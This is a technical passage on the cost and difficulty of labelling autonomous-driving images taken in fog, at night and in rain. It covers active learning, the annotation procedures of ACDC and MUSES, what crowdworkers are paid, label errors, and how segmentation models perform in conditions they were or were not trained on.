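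A quota shouldn't push out the ordinary images. Yu and colleagues trained the same object detector on three sets of 30,000 BDD100K images and measured its average precision (higher is better). Trained only on daytime images, it scored 30.6 by day and 23.6 at other times. Trained only on images from other times, it scored 25.9 by day and 25.3 at other times. A random mixture gave 29.5 by day and 26.0 at other times, so the mixture did best even outside daytime, though by a small margin. Night is common in the BDD100K videos, so we can't tell from this experiment how large a quota a much rarer condition needs.

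Reis and colleagues propose adjusting the selection as the dataset grows. The vehicle would estimate what the dataset already contains, compare that with a target, and save a new image only if it brings the dataset closer to the target. If the target is 1,000 images each of fog and night, and the dataset has 40 of fog and 950 of night, a new fog image is much more useful than a new night image. Once the dataset has 1,000 night images, the vehicle would stop saving them. The paper describes the design but leaves most of the testing in real driving to future work.

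Active learning leaves the choice to the model. The team labels a small first batch, trains a model on it, runs the model on the unlabelled images, and sends the ones it is least sure of to the annotators. Then it retrains the model and repeats the process. One common measure of uncertainty is entropy, computed for each pixel from the probabilities p_c that the model gives to the classes:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

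If the model gives one class 99 percent and another 1 percent for a pixel, H is 0.06. If it gives each 50 percent, H is 0.69. The image's score is the average H over all its pixels.

Mittal, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Best Practices in Active Learning for Semantic Segmentation*, tested this on A2D2, a set of German driving videos with many near-identical frames. They chose 3,000 of about 40,000 frames in several ways and trained a segmentation model on each selection:

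| Selection | mIoU, percent |
|---|---|
| Random | 56.1 |
| Evenly spaced in time | 57.8 |
| Highest entropy | 60.2 |
| Most diverse (core-set) | 60.3 |
| All frames | 66.7 |

The core-set method picks frames so that every frame in the archive is close to a selected one, as measured by the model's internal features. With 7.5 percent of the labels, it closed about 40 percent of the gap between random selection and labelling everything.

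A known weakness of selecting video frames by entropy is that near-copies of a high-scoring frame also score high, so annotators may receive twenty pictures of the same junction. Mittal and colleagues found such clusters among the frames selected by entropy, but the clusters did little harm. Even in a pool where every randomly chosen frame came with the next 21, the core-set method led by only 0.6 points. With very small labelling budgets, the ranking of the methods became unstable.

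All the A2D2 scores come from a single test sequence, so they don't show which method is best for fog. Selecting images by entropy could work badly in fog for two reasons. First, an almost entirely white image has high entropy if the model gives similar probabilities to several classes, but an annotator can't tell what the image shows, so the label adds little. Second, a faint pedestrian who covers 1 percent of the pixels hardly changes the image's average entropy, however high the entropy of those pixels is.

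Active learning can also help with the cheaper task of tagging the weather. *Weather and Light Level Classification for Autonomous Driving* (2021) trained a classifier with an extra module that predicts the size of the classifier's error on each image. People then label the weather in the images with the largest predicted errors. Once the tags are reliable, a team can use them to fill its quotas.

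### Searching for fog with a model trained on clear images

Most of these searches rely on a model that learned mainly from clear images, and it tends to fail on the images the team needs most. Suppose a rule keeps every clip in which the auto-labels show a pedestrian crossing. The detector finds 90 percent of crossings in clear weather and 50 percent in fog, and 0.5 percent of the recorded crossings happen in fog. Their share of the clips that the rule keeps is

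(0.005 × 0.5) / (0.005 × 0.5 + 0.995 × 0.9) = 0.0028

or 0.28 percent, a little over half their share of the recordings. If the rule also requires a cyclist, whom the detector misses just as often and independently, the share falls to about 0.16 percent. The reviewers can't correct this, because they only see clips that the rule has kept. The clips that do get through probably show the thinner fog and the closer pedestrians, which the model already handles best.

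Choosing recordings by model uncertainty doesn't reliably solve the problem, because a model can be confident and wrong. If it labels a grey patch as sky with 99 percent probability, entropy is low, so the patch isn't selected and no annotator sees the pedestrian inside it. *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2020) argues that a robust model should be unsure about invalid regions, and introduces a score that rewards this. It also warns that a model's own labels for dark images contain substantial errors, which carry over into later training. The same errors affect any search over such auto-labels.

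Anomaly detectors, which look for images unlike those in their training set, have an advantage here. A detector trained on clear images should flag a foggy one, even if the fog hides every object in it. But it will also flag dirty lenses and unfamiliar buildings. Reis and colleagues add that most such detectors use a fixed definition of normal until someone retrains them, so they can't detect when the dataset has enough examples of something.

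A team can avoid much of the problem by identifying the weather without the camera. The rear fog lamp, the wipers and nearby weather stations give clues. The time and position of a recording give the height of the sun, which Sakaridis and colleagues used in 2020 to define day, twilight and night. Adding the car's heading shows when the camera faced a low sun. These signals reduce the footage that a person has to watch, though they can't locate a pedestrian in the fog. If fog fills 0.5 percent of 1,000 hours of recordings, one reviewer can watch those five hours in a day.

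## What pixel-level labelling costs, and why bad visibility raises the cost

In a working day, a reviewer who spends two seconds on each image can sort about 14,000 images by weather, while an annotator who labels every pixel finishes two or three foggy images.

### How an annotator draws a street scene

Annotators usually click points around the edge of a region instead of colouring pixels one by one. The labelling program joins the points into a polygon and gives every pixel inside it the class that the annotator chose. Cordts and colleagues asked annotators to work from back to front when making the fine labels in Cityscapes. An annotator might draw a building first, then the road, then a parked car, and last a pedestrian in front of the car. Each new polygon covers part of the ones behind it, so the building's polygon doesn't need an exact edge where it meets the car. The annotator marks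 each boundary only once, and the order of the polygons also records which objects are in front.

Small objects need more exact outlines, because an error of one pixel is a larger part of them. With the camera from the earlier example, a pedestrian half a metre wide and 1.7 m tall covers about 100 by 340 pixels at 10 m and 10 by 34 pixels at 100 m. Treat the pedestrian as a rectangle and suppose the annotator draws the outline one pixel too far out on every side. The label's IoU with the true shape is then

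(100 × 340) / (102 × 342) = 0.97 at 10 m

(10 × 34) / (12 × 36) = 0.79 at 100 m

A two-pixel error lowers the second figure to 0.64. Fog makes the edge faint, so errors of that size become more likely for the pedestrians who are already hardest to label.

A second person then checks the drawing. To test consistency, Cordts and colleagues had different annotators label the same 30 images. The two versions agreed on 96 percent of pixels, or 98 percent excluding those either annotator marked as void. But like plain pixel accuracy, this figure would hardly fall if one annotator missed every distant pedestrian. Agreement on single objects is lower. In *PanorAMS* (2022), a project on finding objects in street scenes, an expert drew boxes on the same crowded images twice, and the median IoU between attempts was 0.83. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, reached 0.72 against the expert's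 boxes.

### Seconds for a box, hours for a fine label

The traditional way to draw a box is to click on its corners, which often lie outside the object, and then adjust the edges. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) cites a median of 42 seconds per box for this method, with 25.5 seconds spent on drawing and the rest on checks. Its own annotators instead clicked on the object's top, bottom, left-most and right-most points, which took 7.4 seconds per box. *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (2017) had found that this method produces boxes as good as the traditional one.

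An average Cityscapes image contains 17.9 people and vehicles. Drawing a box around each one takes 7 seconds, or about two minutes per image. *Weakly- and Semi-Supervised Panoptic Segmentation* (2018) adds about a minute for tags that name uncountable things, such as road and sky, in different parts of the image, for a total of about three minutes.

Polygons take longer to draw. *From colouring-in to pointillism* (2022) uses a figure of 80 seconds for outlining one object in everyday photographs. At that rate, outlining the people and vehicles in a Cityscapes image would take 24 minutes. Cordts and colleagues report that labelling a whole image took more than 1.5 hours, so most of the time was probably spent on buildings, poles, signs, trees and quality control.

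For the coarse labels in Cityscapes, annotators had less than 7 minutes an image. They drew rough polygons, and the only rule was that each polygon contain pixels of a single class. These polygons cover 67.5 percent of the pixels, compared with 97.1 percent for the fine labels. An annotator can therefore label two thirds of an image in 7 minutes, but needs more than 80 further minutes, including checks, to label most of the rest, which contains nearly all the boundaries and many of the small objects.

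Other street images take about as long to label as those in Cityscapes. For *Urban Scene Semantic Segmentation with Low-Cost Coarse Annotation* (2022), Das, Xian and colleagues labelled ten BDD100K images themselves and needed about 75 minutes for each. At that speed, finely labelling one frame from each of BDD100K's 100,000 videos would take 125,000 hours. The 10,000 images that did get pixel-level labels would take 12,500 hours.

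Images taken in bad weather take much longer to label. Sakaridis and colleagues report an average of 3.3 hours per image for ACDC, including quality control. *MUSES* (Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2024) reports 4.6 hours per image for a Swiss dataset of 2,500 images, 2,000 of which show night, fog, rain or snow. The MUSES labels also separate individual people and vehicles. The wages in the table are illustrative.

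| Type of label | Time per image | Labour at $5 an hour | Labour at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes and tags, Cityscapes | 3 minutes | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| Coarse outlines, Cityscapes | 7 minutes | $0.58 | $2.33 |
| Fine labels, BDD100K | 75 minutes | $6.25 | $25 |
| Fine labels, Cityscapes | 1.5 hours | $7.50 | $30 |
| Fine labels, ACDC | 3.3 hours | $16.50 | $66 |
| Fine labels with individuals, MUSES | 4.6 hours | $23 | $92 |

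Labelling all 4,006 ACDC images at 3.3 hours each takes about 13,200 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person. The work would cost $66,000 at $5 an hour and $264,000 at $20. At the Cityscapes speed, the same number of images would take about 6,000 hours.

### ACDC's two stages

Much of the extra time comes from labelling each image twice. Sakaridis and colleagues designed the procedure for images in which some parts are too dark or too foggy to recognise:

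1. The annotator sees only the degraded image and labels the pixels whose class is beyond question. All others stay blank.
2. A quality check follows.
3. The annotator now also gets a clear-weather image of the same place and the video that the degraded frame came from. With their help, the annotator fills in blank areas and corrects mistakes. Whatever is still unclear stays blank, and training and scoring skip it.
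4. A second quality check follows.
5. A comparison of the draft with the final version gives a mask. A pixel counts as invalid if its label changed between the two, and as valid if it stayed the same.

About 85 percent of pixels in ACDC have a label and count as valid. Annotators could label another 7.5 percent only with the extra material, and they left the last 7.5 percent blank. Sakaridis and colleagues limited drawing in the correction stage to 20 minutes per image and told annotators to start with traffic participants and distant or unclear objects. With more time, annotators might have left fewer pixels blank.

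Annotators draft the labels from the foggy image before they see the clear one. An annotator who already knew from the clear image that a grey patch was a wall could no longer judge whether the foggy image shows it. The draft records what a careful person can recognise from the foggy image alone, which is the most anyone can reasonably expect of a model with a single camera image.

The mask makes a different kind of score possible, which Sakaridis and colleagues had introduced in 2019 together with their night dataset, Dark Zurich. Under this score, a model may answer "invalid" for a pixel when its confidence is low. Their longer 2020 paper on the same work defines it as an extension of IoU:

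UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

where TI counts the pixels of a class that the model rightly calls invalid and FI those that it wrongly calls invalid. Suppose a pedestrian covers 100 pixels, of which 40 are lost in darkness. A model that finds the 60 visible pixels and labels the dark ones as road scores 60/100 = 0.6. If it calls the dark ones invalid instead, it scores (60 + 40)/100 = 1. If it calls the whole pedestrian invalid, only 40 of those answers are right, and the score drops to 0.4. A model can't raise its score by always refusing to answer.

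Models are poor at making this distinction by themselves. On ACDC's night images, the model DeepLabv3+ scored 59.2 percent when it had to assign a class to every pixel. Its score averaged over many confidence thresholds was 59.1 percent with its own confidence values and 67.1 percent with the true mask instead. A car could slow down if its system detected which parts of the image it couldn't interpret, so the mask may be worth paying for even if it adds little to ordinary segmentation.

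### Why someone has to drive the route again

The clear image for step 3 has to come from another day, so ACDC needed a second drive along each route. The program that paired the two drives by GPS kept the frames in driving order. Otherwise, it could have matched a frame to another pass through the same junction in a different direction.

At the rates assumed earlier, the second drive adds only about $0.56 to each scene. But the team has to know the route and return to it before roadworks or new buildings change the view. That is practical for a research group in Switzerland, but hardly for a collection of drivers' own videos like BDD100K. A robotaxi company that serves the same streets every day probably already has suitable clear images, if it has kept them.

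A clear image of the same place helps annotators identify only things that stay there, such as a building in a dark area or a pavement under snow. For people and vehicles, they depend on the video, where a faint shape may become recognisable as a cyclist as the car gets closer. The camera also never returns to exactly the same position, so the Dark Zurich annotators drew cautious outlines in the invalid regions and left unlabelled strips around the borders to avoid giving any pixel the wrong class. These labels are reliable, but they teach a model little about where objects in the dark begin and end.

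### What the extra hours buy

MUSES follows the same two-stage plan with more material. In the correction stage, annotators could also consult brightened versions of the image, lidar points and the output of an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness and copes with very dark and very bright areas at once. Brödermann and colleagues list the average times by how hard each scene was to label:

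| Difficulty | Scenes | Draft and check | Correction and check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 728 | 1 h 15 min | 1 h 45 min | 3 h |
| Medium | 1,345 | 2 h 45 min | 2 h 55 min | 5 h 40 min |
| Hard | 265 | 3 h 50 min | 3 h 30 min | 7 h 20 min |
| Very hard | 9 | 4 h 40 min | 4 h | 8 h 40 min |

These figures add up to 11,827 hours, the same total the paper gives for all 2,500 images. But the table covers only 2,347 scenes, so the true average may be closer to 5 hours than to 4.6. Quality control takes 47 percent of the time.

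Part of the labelling time came from the method rather than the weather. Even an easy scene took 3 hours, twice the Cityscapes figure, because two people worked on it in each of two stages. The draft for an easy scene took 1 hour 15 minutes, close to an ordinary fine label, and the draft for a hard one took three times as long. The paper doesn't break the times down by weather, so some of that difference may come from crowded streets. Foggy images contained only 2 people or vehicles on average, compared with nearly 10 in clear weather, partly because the thick fog was mostly in the countryside. A foggy image can be hard to interpret but have few objects to draw.

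The weather does show clearly in how many pixels were difficult. Brödermann and colleagues count a pixel as difficult if its class changed between the stages or stayed unknown:

| Condition | Difficult pixels, percent |
|---|---|
| Clear | 14 |
| Snow | 19 |
| Rain | 23 |
| Fog | 41 |
| All daytime images | 10 |
| All night images | 44 |

The clear group has a higher share than the daytime images because it includes clear nights. Lidar was of limited help in fog, where 22 percent of the labelled people and vehicles returned no lidar points and another 21 percent returned fewer than ten.

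To find out whether the correction stage improves a model, Brödermann and colleagues trained one version on the drafts and another on the final labels:

| Test set | Trained on drafts, mIoU | Trained on final labels, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 73.3 | 73.1 |
| ACDC | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| MUSES | 73.8 | 77.1 |

The corrections helped in bad conditions but made no real difference in clear daytime scenes. The 2-point gain on ACDC is the better evidence, because a different team made those labels. On MUSES, the same annotators made the training and test labels, so part of the 3.3-point gain could reflect their habits. The experiment also doesn't settle whether the money would have been better spent elsewhere. Correction takes about half the labelling time, so the same budget would pay for draft labels on roughly twice as many images. That might be a better use of the money for a team with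 plenty of unlabelled night footage, but a team with only a few hundred foggy images has no extra images to label.

### What labelling workers earn

The $5 and $20 wages are assumptions, but one experiment with Cityscapes images gives an actual rate. *Block Annotation* (2020) divided each image into 100 blocks and paid crowdworkers $0.06 per block, or $6 for a full image. Labelling one block took an expert 1.56 percent of the effort of a full image, which is 84 seconds if the full image takes 1.5 hours. A crowdworker as fast as the expert would earn about $2.56 an hour. At that wage, the labour for ACDC would cost about $34,000.

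The seven workers had passed a pilot study, and the researchers found their outlines visually comparable to the experts'. Low pay therefore doesn't always mean poor labels. But when workers are paid a fixed price per block, bad visibility lowers their hourly wage. If a dark block takes 2.2 times as long to label, as ACDC images did compared with Cityscapes images, the wage falls to about $1.17 an hour. A worker can avoid the loss by guessing what is in the dark area instead of studying it, and a checker who sees only the same dark image may not notice.

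Public price lists don't show what it costs to label a foggy image. When the labelling service of the cloud provider AWS uses Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the customer sets the payment for each task. AWS assigns three workers to each image for semantic segmentation and five for bounding boxes, so a customer who keeps these defaults pays several workers to label the same image. A customer of a labelling company also pays for its managers, software and profit, which the wages here don't include.

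AWS doesn't accept images with personally identifiable information for Mechanical Turk. A team that wants to have street scenes labelled there must first remove recognisable faces and number plates, which is also labelling work. For MUSES, people drew a box around every recognisable face and plate, a program blurred the boxed areas, and someone then checked each image.

Research on the workers describes a global market with very low pay. *Crowdsourced Production of AI Training Data* (Schmidt, 2019) examines the platforms that label driving data. Schmidt dates the car industry's high demand for such labels to 2017 and argues that this demand has changed the crowdwork business. He interviewed crowdworkers and the heads of new specialised platforms, according to Böckler Impuls (2019), a newsletter from the foundation that paid for the study.

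A press release about the study on idw, a German science news service, links the low prices partly to the crisis in Venezuela. Hundreds of thousands of well-qualified Venezuelans in need offered their work very cheaply, and on some platforms they made up 75 percent of the workforce. Workers in Europe and the United States found jobs only in niches, or accepted very low pay because they didn't depend on the income. The clients could afford to pay more, according to the release.

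Other researchers reach similar conclusions. *Micro-work, artificial intelligence and the automotive industry* calls the car industry one of the largest clients for this kind of low-paid work, which it describes as part of long supply chains. *Elsewheres of AI* discusses the Data Workers' Inquiry, a Berlin project that investigates such outsourcing companies and makes video documentaries about them.

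Cheap labour is harder to use for bad-weather images. The ACDC team used professional annotators to keep the quality high, and the two-stage method depends on people leaving a pixel blank when they are unsure. A company can't easily split that work into six-cent tasks, because one block of a foggy image gives the worker even less context than the whole image.

### When labelling costs more than collection

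Whether labelling or driving takes more of the budget depends mainly on how common the condition is. If a condition fills a share p of driving time, the earlier formula puts the collection cost of one scene at c/(p·r), where c is the hourly cost of the vehicle and r the number of distinct scenes an hour. With a wage w and h hours of work on each image, labelling costs w·h. The two are equal when

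p = c / (r·w·h)

For c = $100, r = 180 and h = 3.3, the break-even share is 3.4 percent if labelling costs $5 an hour and 0.8 percent if it costs $20. Collection costs more than labelling only for conditions rarer than the break-even share. The next table compares the illustrative collection costs from earlier sections with labelling costs of $16.50 to $66 an image.

| Scene | Collection cost | Larger cost |
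|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing in fog at night, met by chance | $93,000 | Collection |
| Fog, met by chance (0.5 percent of driving) | $111 | Collection |
| Rain in Los Angeles (3 percent) | $19 | Labelling at $20 an hour, about equal at $5 |
| Fog, with drives timed by the forecast | $3.30 | Labelling |
| Night (30 percent) | $1.85 | Labelling |
| Fog already in an archive | Less than $0.10 for the search | Labelling |

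Whether collecting or labelling foggy images costs more depends on how the team gets the footage. A team that waits for fog to occur on ordinary drives spends most of its money on driving. If it schedules drives for when fog is forecast, labelling costs 5 to 20 times as much as collection. For a company with a large archive of footage, nearly all the cost of another foggy training image, apart from storage, is the annotator's time.

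Drawing boxes instead of labelling every pixel takes three minutes an image, which costs $1 at $20 an hour. Collection then costs more than labelling for every condition that fills less than 56 percent of driving time. If a team spends $111 to find a foggy scene, boxes add less than 1 percent to that cost, while pixel-level labels add 60 percent. This may be one reason so many recent bad-weather datasets have only boxes.

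### Label errors in dark and foggy images

BDD100K was labelled without the extra stage. *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2019) reports a detailed inspection of the dataset's 345 night images with pixel-level labels. About 70 percent of them had labelling errors, especially in dark regions, that were severe enough to make the images unsuitable for testing. Sakaridis and colleagues attribute such errors to using the same labelling process for bad conditions as for clear daytime images.

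BDD100K also has labelling errors that better visibility wouldn't have prevented. *Improving Predictive Performance and Calibration by Weight Fusion in Semantic Segmentation* (2022) reports objects with correct outlines but the wrong class, attributes them to a systematic error in the labelling tool, and corrects the labels before using them. A count of all the errors in BDD100K would therefore overstate the effect of darkness.

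NightCity, a larger set of 4,297 night images, also had labelling errors. For *Disentangle then Parse* (2023), researchers corrected missing and wrong labels in 2,554 of the set's label maps, or 59 percent, though some of those corrections may have been small. *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets via Deep Learning* (2022) shows objects that annotators overlooked or gave the wrong class even in Cityscapes, which has good weather and was carefully checked.

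Errors in test labels can make a worse model score higher. Suppose the test images contain 100 pedestrian pixels, and an annotator labelled 30 of them as road because of fog. A perfect model marks all 100 as pedestrian, but 30 count as false alarms, so its IoU is 0.7. A model that misses those 30 pixels scores 1, so anyone choosing by IoU would pick it over the perfect model.

Leaving those pixels blank avoids this reversal, but it makes the test easier. Brödermann and colleagues scored one model against both their draft and final labels, using panoptic quality, a measure that combines finding each object with outlining it accurately. The model scored 58.0 percent against the drafts and 46.9 percent against the final labels. At night the gap was 12.3 points. The model's output was the same in both cases, so a published score for bad weather depends heavily on how hard the annotators tried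 to label what they could barely see.

Consistent labelling errors harm training more than scattered ones. If annotators sometimes confuse a wall with a building, the mistakes partly cancel out over many images. But if they usually label black areas at the top of a night image as sky, when many are unlit buildings and trees, the model learns to do the same, and more images labelled this way reinforce the error.

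### How to label a reflection on a wet road

A red patch on wet asphalt may be the reflection of a brake light. Its colour and shape come from the car, but the pixels show the surface of the road. Cityscapes uses 19 classes for scoring, which ACDC and MUSES adopted. None of them is for water or reflections, so the annotator has to label the patch as road or car, or leave it unlabelled.

For driving, the best label for the red reflection is "road". *The Cityscapes Dataset*, an early description of the dataset by Cordts, Omran and colleagues, defines road as the place "where cars drive or stand", and a vehicle can drive over a reflection. The label "car" would teach the model to see an obstacle there. Leaving the reflection unlabelled is safe, but training skips unlabelled pixels, so the model never learns that the reflection is harmless.

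The same principle applies to raindrops on the lens as to reflections. Annotators label the first solid surface outside the camera along the line of sight. For a reflection this is the road, and for a droplet it is whatever lies behind the water. In MUSES, annotators used the other sensors to label the scene behind a droplet.

Annotators need a written rule, because a mixture of answers has a predictable effect. Suppose they label a share q of such patches as car and the rest as road, with nothing in the image to explain the difference. If the model gives "car" the probability s, the usual training loss averages

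−q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s)

This is lowest at s = q. If 30 percent of the labels are "car", the model learns to assign "car" a probability of 30 percent at every similar reflection, however many images it is trained on.

ACDC's clear-weather image helps the annotator by showing the dry road and kerb without the reflections. If the annotator mistook a reflection for an object in the draft and corrected it later, the mask also marks those pixels as invalid. The mask doesn't record why they are invalid, so a developer can't use it to find all the reflections and test a model on them. A second layer of labels could make this possible by outlining each reflection while keeping "road" as the class. At 80 seconds an outline, four reflections would add about five minutes to the 3.3 hours it takes to label an ACDC image. At $20 an hour, that would add less than $2.

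Standing water is harder to fit into the existing classes. A shallow puddle is still road, but cars neither drive nor stand in a flooded underpass, and the two may look the same in the image. The clear-weather image shows dry asphalt in both cases. To label the depth, an annotator would need a measurement from the day of the flood.

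## How models perform in conditions they have seldom seen

Sakaridis and colleagues used the ACDC labels to measure how much accuracy a model loses when its training images show only clear days. On ACDC's 2,000 test images, they compared four segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes with versions trained on ACDC's 1,600 training images. The table gives mIoU in percent.

| Network | Trained on Cityscapes: all conditions | Night only | Trained on ACDC: all conditions | Night only |
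|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2 | 38.0 | 30.1 | 55.3 | 45.3 |
| RefineNet | 43.7 | 29.0 | 65.3 | 55.5 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 41.6 | 25.0 | 70.0 | 60.9 |
| HRNet | 35.3 | 20.6 | 75.0 | 65.3 |

HRNet, the most recent of the four models, scores 80.4 percent on Cityscapes when trained on it. That version scores 45 points lower on ACDC, while a version trained on ACDC comes within about five points of the Cityscapes score. These results are from 2021, and larger models have since produced considerably different ones.

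At night, the ranking of the four networks reverses completely depending on whether they have trained on ACDC. HRNet is the best of them with that training and the worst without it. A developer who picks a network by its clear-weather score may therefore pick the one that does worst in the dark. Sakaridis and colleagues suspected that HRNet has enough capacity to overfit to Cityscapes, learning details that hold only for those images. To check, they trained it on both datasets, and it scored 81.2 percent on Cityscapes and 74.8 percent on ACDC. One network could therefore handle both, and the adverse images did not hurt its performance in clear weather.

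Weather accounts for only part of the 40 points that HRNet gained. ACDC's training and test images come from the same model of camera and mostly from Swiss towns, while the Cityscapes images come from a different camera and other cities. No place appears in both ACDC's training and test images, so the networks can't have memorised the streets, but they could still have adapted to the camera and to Swiss roads.

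### Training in one condition and testing in another

A second experiment helps separate these effects. Sakaridis and colleagues trained DeepLabv3+ on the 400 training images of a single condition, then tested it on all four conditions.

| Training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| ACDC fog | 68.7 | 40.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| ACDC night | 58.5 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
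| ACDC rain | 65.2 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| ACDC snow | 59.2 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

The version trained on rain scored 46.0 percent at night, 21 points more than the Cityscapes version, although its ACDC training images were all taken by day. Training on night images added another 13.2 points. So more than half of the improvement at night did not require night images. It probably came from a mixture of the camera, the roads and a general tolerance of poor images.

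The same subtraction gives a rough value for images of each condition. Training on images of the test condition, rather than the best substitute, added 3.5 points of mIoU in fog, 4.2 in rain, 7.0 in snow and 13.2 at night. In fog, foggy training images added 23 points and rain images alone added 19.5. At the rates assumed earlier, a foggy scene met by chance in San Francisco costs about ten times as much to collect as a rainy one, so a team with no foggy footage could get much of the benefit for less money from rain, at least as measured by mIoU.

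The version trained on night images averaged 54.6 percent on the other three conditions, while the versions trained on those conditions averaged 41.6 percent at night. Sakaridis and colleagues infer that what a network learns from night images generalises better, but they don't explain why.

One plausible reason is that brightness varies widely within a night image, from lit shop fronts to nearly black walls, so a network can't rely on simple cues. In fog, rain and snow by day, the sky is nearly always the pale area at the top of the picture. A network that learns to identify the sky this way will do well in all three conditions but fail when the sky is black. A network trained at night has to rely more on shapes and positions, which still work by day.

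But part of the asymmetry comes from the test images. Night is hard for every version, including the one trained on it, which reached only 59.2 percent. A fairer comparison divides each score by the score of the version trained on the condition being tested:

relative score = score of the outside version / score of the matching version

The night version scores 58.5 in fog, which is 85 percent of the fog version's 68.7. The fog version scores 40.7 at night, which is 69 percent of the night version's 59.2. On average, the night version reaches 77 percent of the matching version's score in the other conditions, and the other three versions reach 70 percent of the night version's score at night. Measured this way, the night version's advantage remains but is much smaller. It disappears between night and rain, where the night version reaches 76 percent in rain and the rain version reaches 78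 percent at night.

The result does not make night images a good substitute for images of bad weather. The night version scored lowest of the three possible substitutes in each of the daytime conditions (fog, rain and snow). The camera's position may have contributed, since the ACDC team filmed those conditions through the windscreen and night from in front of it.

### People in fog and trucks at night

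The average over 19 classes conceals which objects a model loses. These are the IoU scores of DeepLabv3+ for some of the classes, with each version trained and tested on the same condition:

| Class | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 93.8 | 94.7 | 92.8 | 91.9 |
| Pavement | 77.4 | 75.9 | 77.4 | 70.9 |
| Sky | 98.2 | 84.2 | 98.6 | 97.6 |
| Person | 53.5 | 67.4 | 70.8 | 78.2 |
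| Bicycle | 40.1 | 49.8 | 66.1 | 69.4 |
| Truck | 69.3 | 8.3 | 67.7 | 61.7 |
| Mean of all 19 | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 |

Averaged across classes, models score much higher in fog than at night, but they score 14 points lower on people and 10 points lower on bicycles. Sakaridis and colleagues attribute these lower scores to the loss of contrast in fog combined with the few pixels that a distant person covers. Scores for road and pavement are lowest in snow, which makes the two look alike.

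The score for trucks at night, 8.3 percent, is so far below the scores in other conditions that it alone lowers the night mean by about three points. The night images may contain few trucks, in which case a few mistakes can sharply lower the score for the class. Some of the apparent effect of darkness could therefore be due to a shortage of truck examples.

### What the next hundred labels are worth

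To see how many adverse labels a model needs, Sakaridis and colleagues also trained DeepLabv2, the oldest network in the comparison, on 100 and 200 ACDC images. At 3.3 hours an image, their results convert into labelling time as follows:

| Training images | mIoU, percent | Extra labelling hours | Hours per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes only | 38.0 | – | – |
| 100 from ACDC | 47.1 | 330 | 36 |
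| 200 from ACDC | 49.3 | 330 | 150 |
| 1,600 from ACDC | 55.3 | 4,620 | 770 |

The first 100 labels took 330 hours and came with a gain of 9.1 points. The next 1,500 took 4,950 hours and added 8.2 points, so each point took about 17 times as much work. At $20 an hour, the labor cost per point rises from about $725 to about $12,000.

Going from 100 to 200 images added 2.2 points. Three more doublings, to 1,600 images, added 6.0 points, or 2.0 per doubling. Udandarao and colleagues found the same logarithmic pattern for concepts in web images. If the pattern continued, the next two points would require another 1,600 images and 5,280 hours of labelling. Three increments are too few to establish a law, but they give a team some idea of what to expect.

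The models with 100, 200 and 1,600 labels trained on ACDC, and the paper doesn't describe them as starting from the Cityscapes model in the first row. The comparison shows that 100 images from the right conditions, camera and country can beat a far larger set from the wrong ones. Training a Cityscapes model further on those 100 images might work better still, since the model would keep what it had already learned.

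The 9.1 points were also distributed very unevenly:

| Class | Cityscapes only | 100 from ACDC | 1,600 from ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 44.2 | 87.7 | 92.5 |
| Pavement | 26.2 | 54.8 | 62.3 |
| Building | 51.1 | 76.4 | 80.8 |
| Car | 71.2 | 74.9 | 79.9 |
| Person | 43.1 | 42.5 | 51.1 |
| Rider | 22.1 | 16.5 | 26.5 |

Sky, pavement and buildings account for more than half of the gain. With 100 labels, the score for people didn't rise and the score for riders fell. Street images always show plenty of building and usually some sky, so 100 of them provide millions of such pixels but may include only a few riders. The cheap early labels mostly taught the network to recognize a grey or black sky. The classes that matter most in a collision improved only with the expensive later labels.

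Labels from other conditions can still help. HRNet scored 70.8 percent in fog when it trained on only the 400 foggy images, and adding the 1,200 images from other conditions raised that to 74.7 percent. Training on all 1,600 images instead of a single condition also raised its score by 2.1 points at night, 5.0 in rain and 6.1 in snow. DeepLabv3+ gained much less and lost 0.9 points in snow.

Trained on the same 1,600 labeled images of adverse conditions, HRNet scored nearly 20 points higher than DeepLabv2. At two points per doubling of the training set, DeepLabv2 would need about ten doublings, or more than a million images, to catch up. Once the adverse-condition labels existed, switching to a better network was plainly cheaper than labeling more images. The better network gave no advantage without those labels, as the versions trained on Cityscapes showed.

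### Large pre-trained models

By 2025, a network trained without any ACDC images could score higher on ACDC than HRNet had with all 1,600 labels. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025) lists test scores of 77.9 percent for VLTSeg and 77.6 percent for REIN, neither of which needs images of the target conditions. Both methods start from a large network already trained on a very broad collection of images. VLTSeg builds on a version of CLIP, and REIN leaves the large network unchanged and trains only small added modules.

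The broad collection probably includes many photographs of foggy or dark streets, though without pixel-level labels. The model has therefore very likely been trained on images of fog, even though few of its labelled driving images show it. This may explain why labelled examples matter less now than in 2021.

Shapiro and colleagues at Bosch, the German car-parts supplier, measured how much real images of adverse conditions still matter. They tuned one version of a Cityscapes-trained REIN model on only the clear images in ACDC, and another on both the clear images and the real adverse ones. The mIoU scores below are from the validation set, which is smaller than the test set used for the scores above.

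| Tuned on | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Clear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 83.5 | 57.8 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 75.1 |
| Clear and adverse images | 85.5 | 62.1 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 78.8 | 78.3 |

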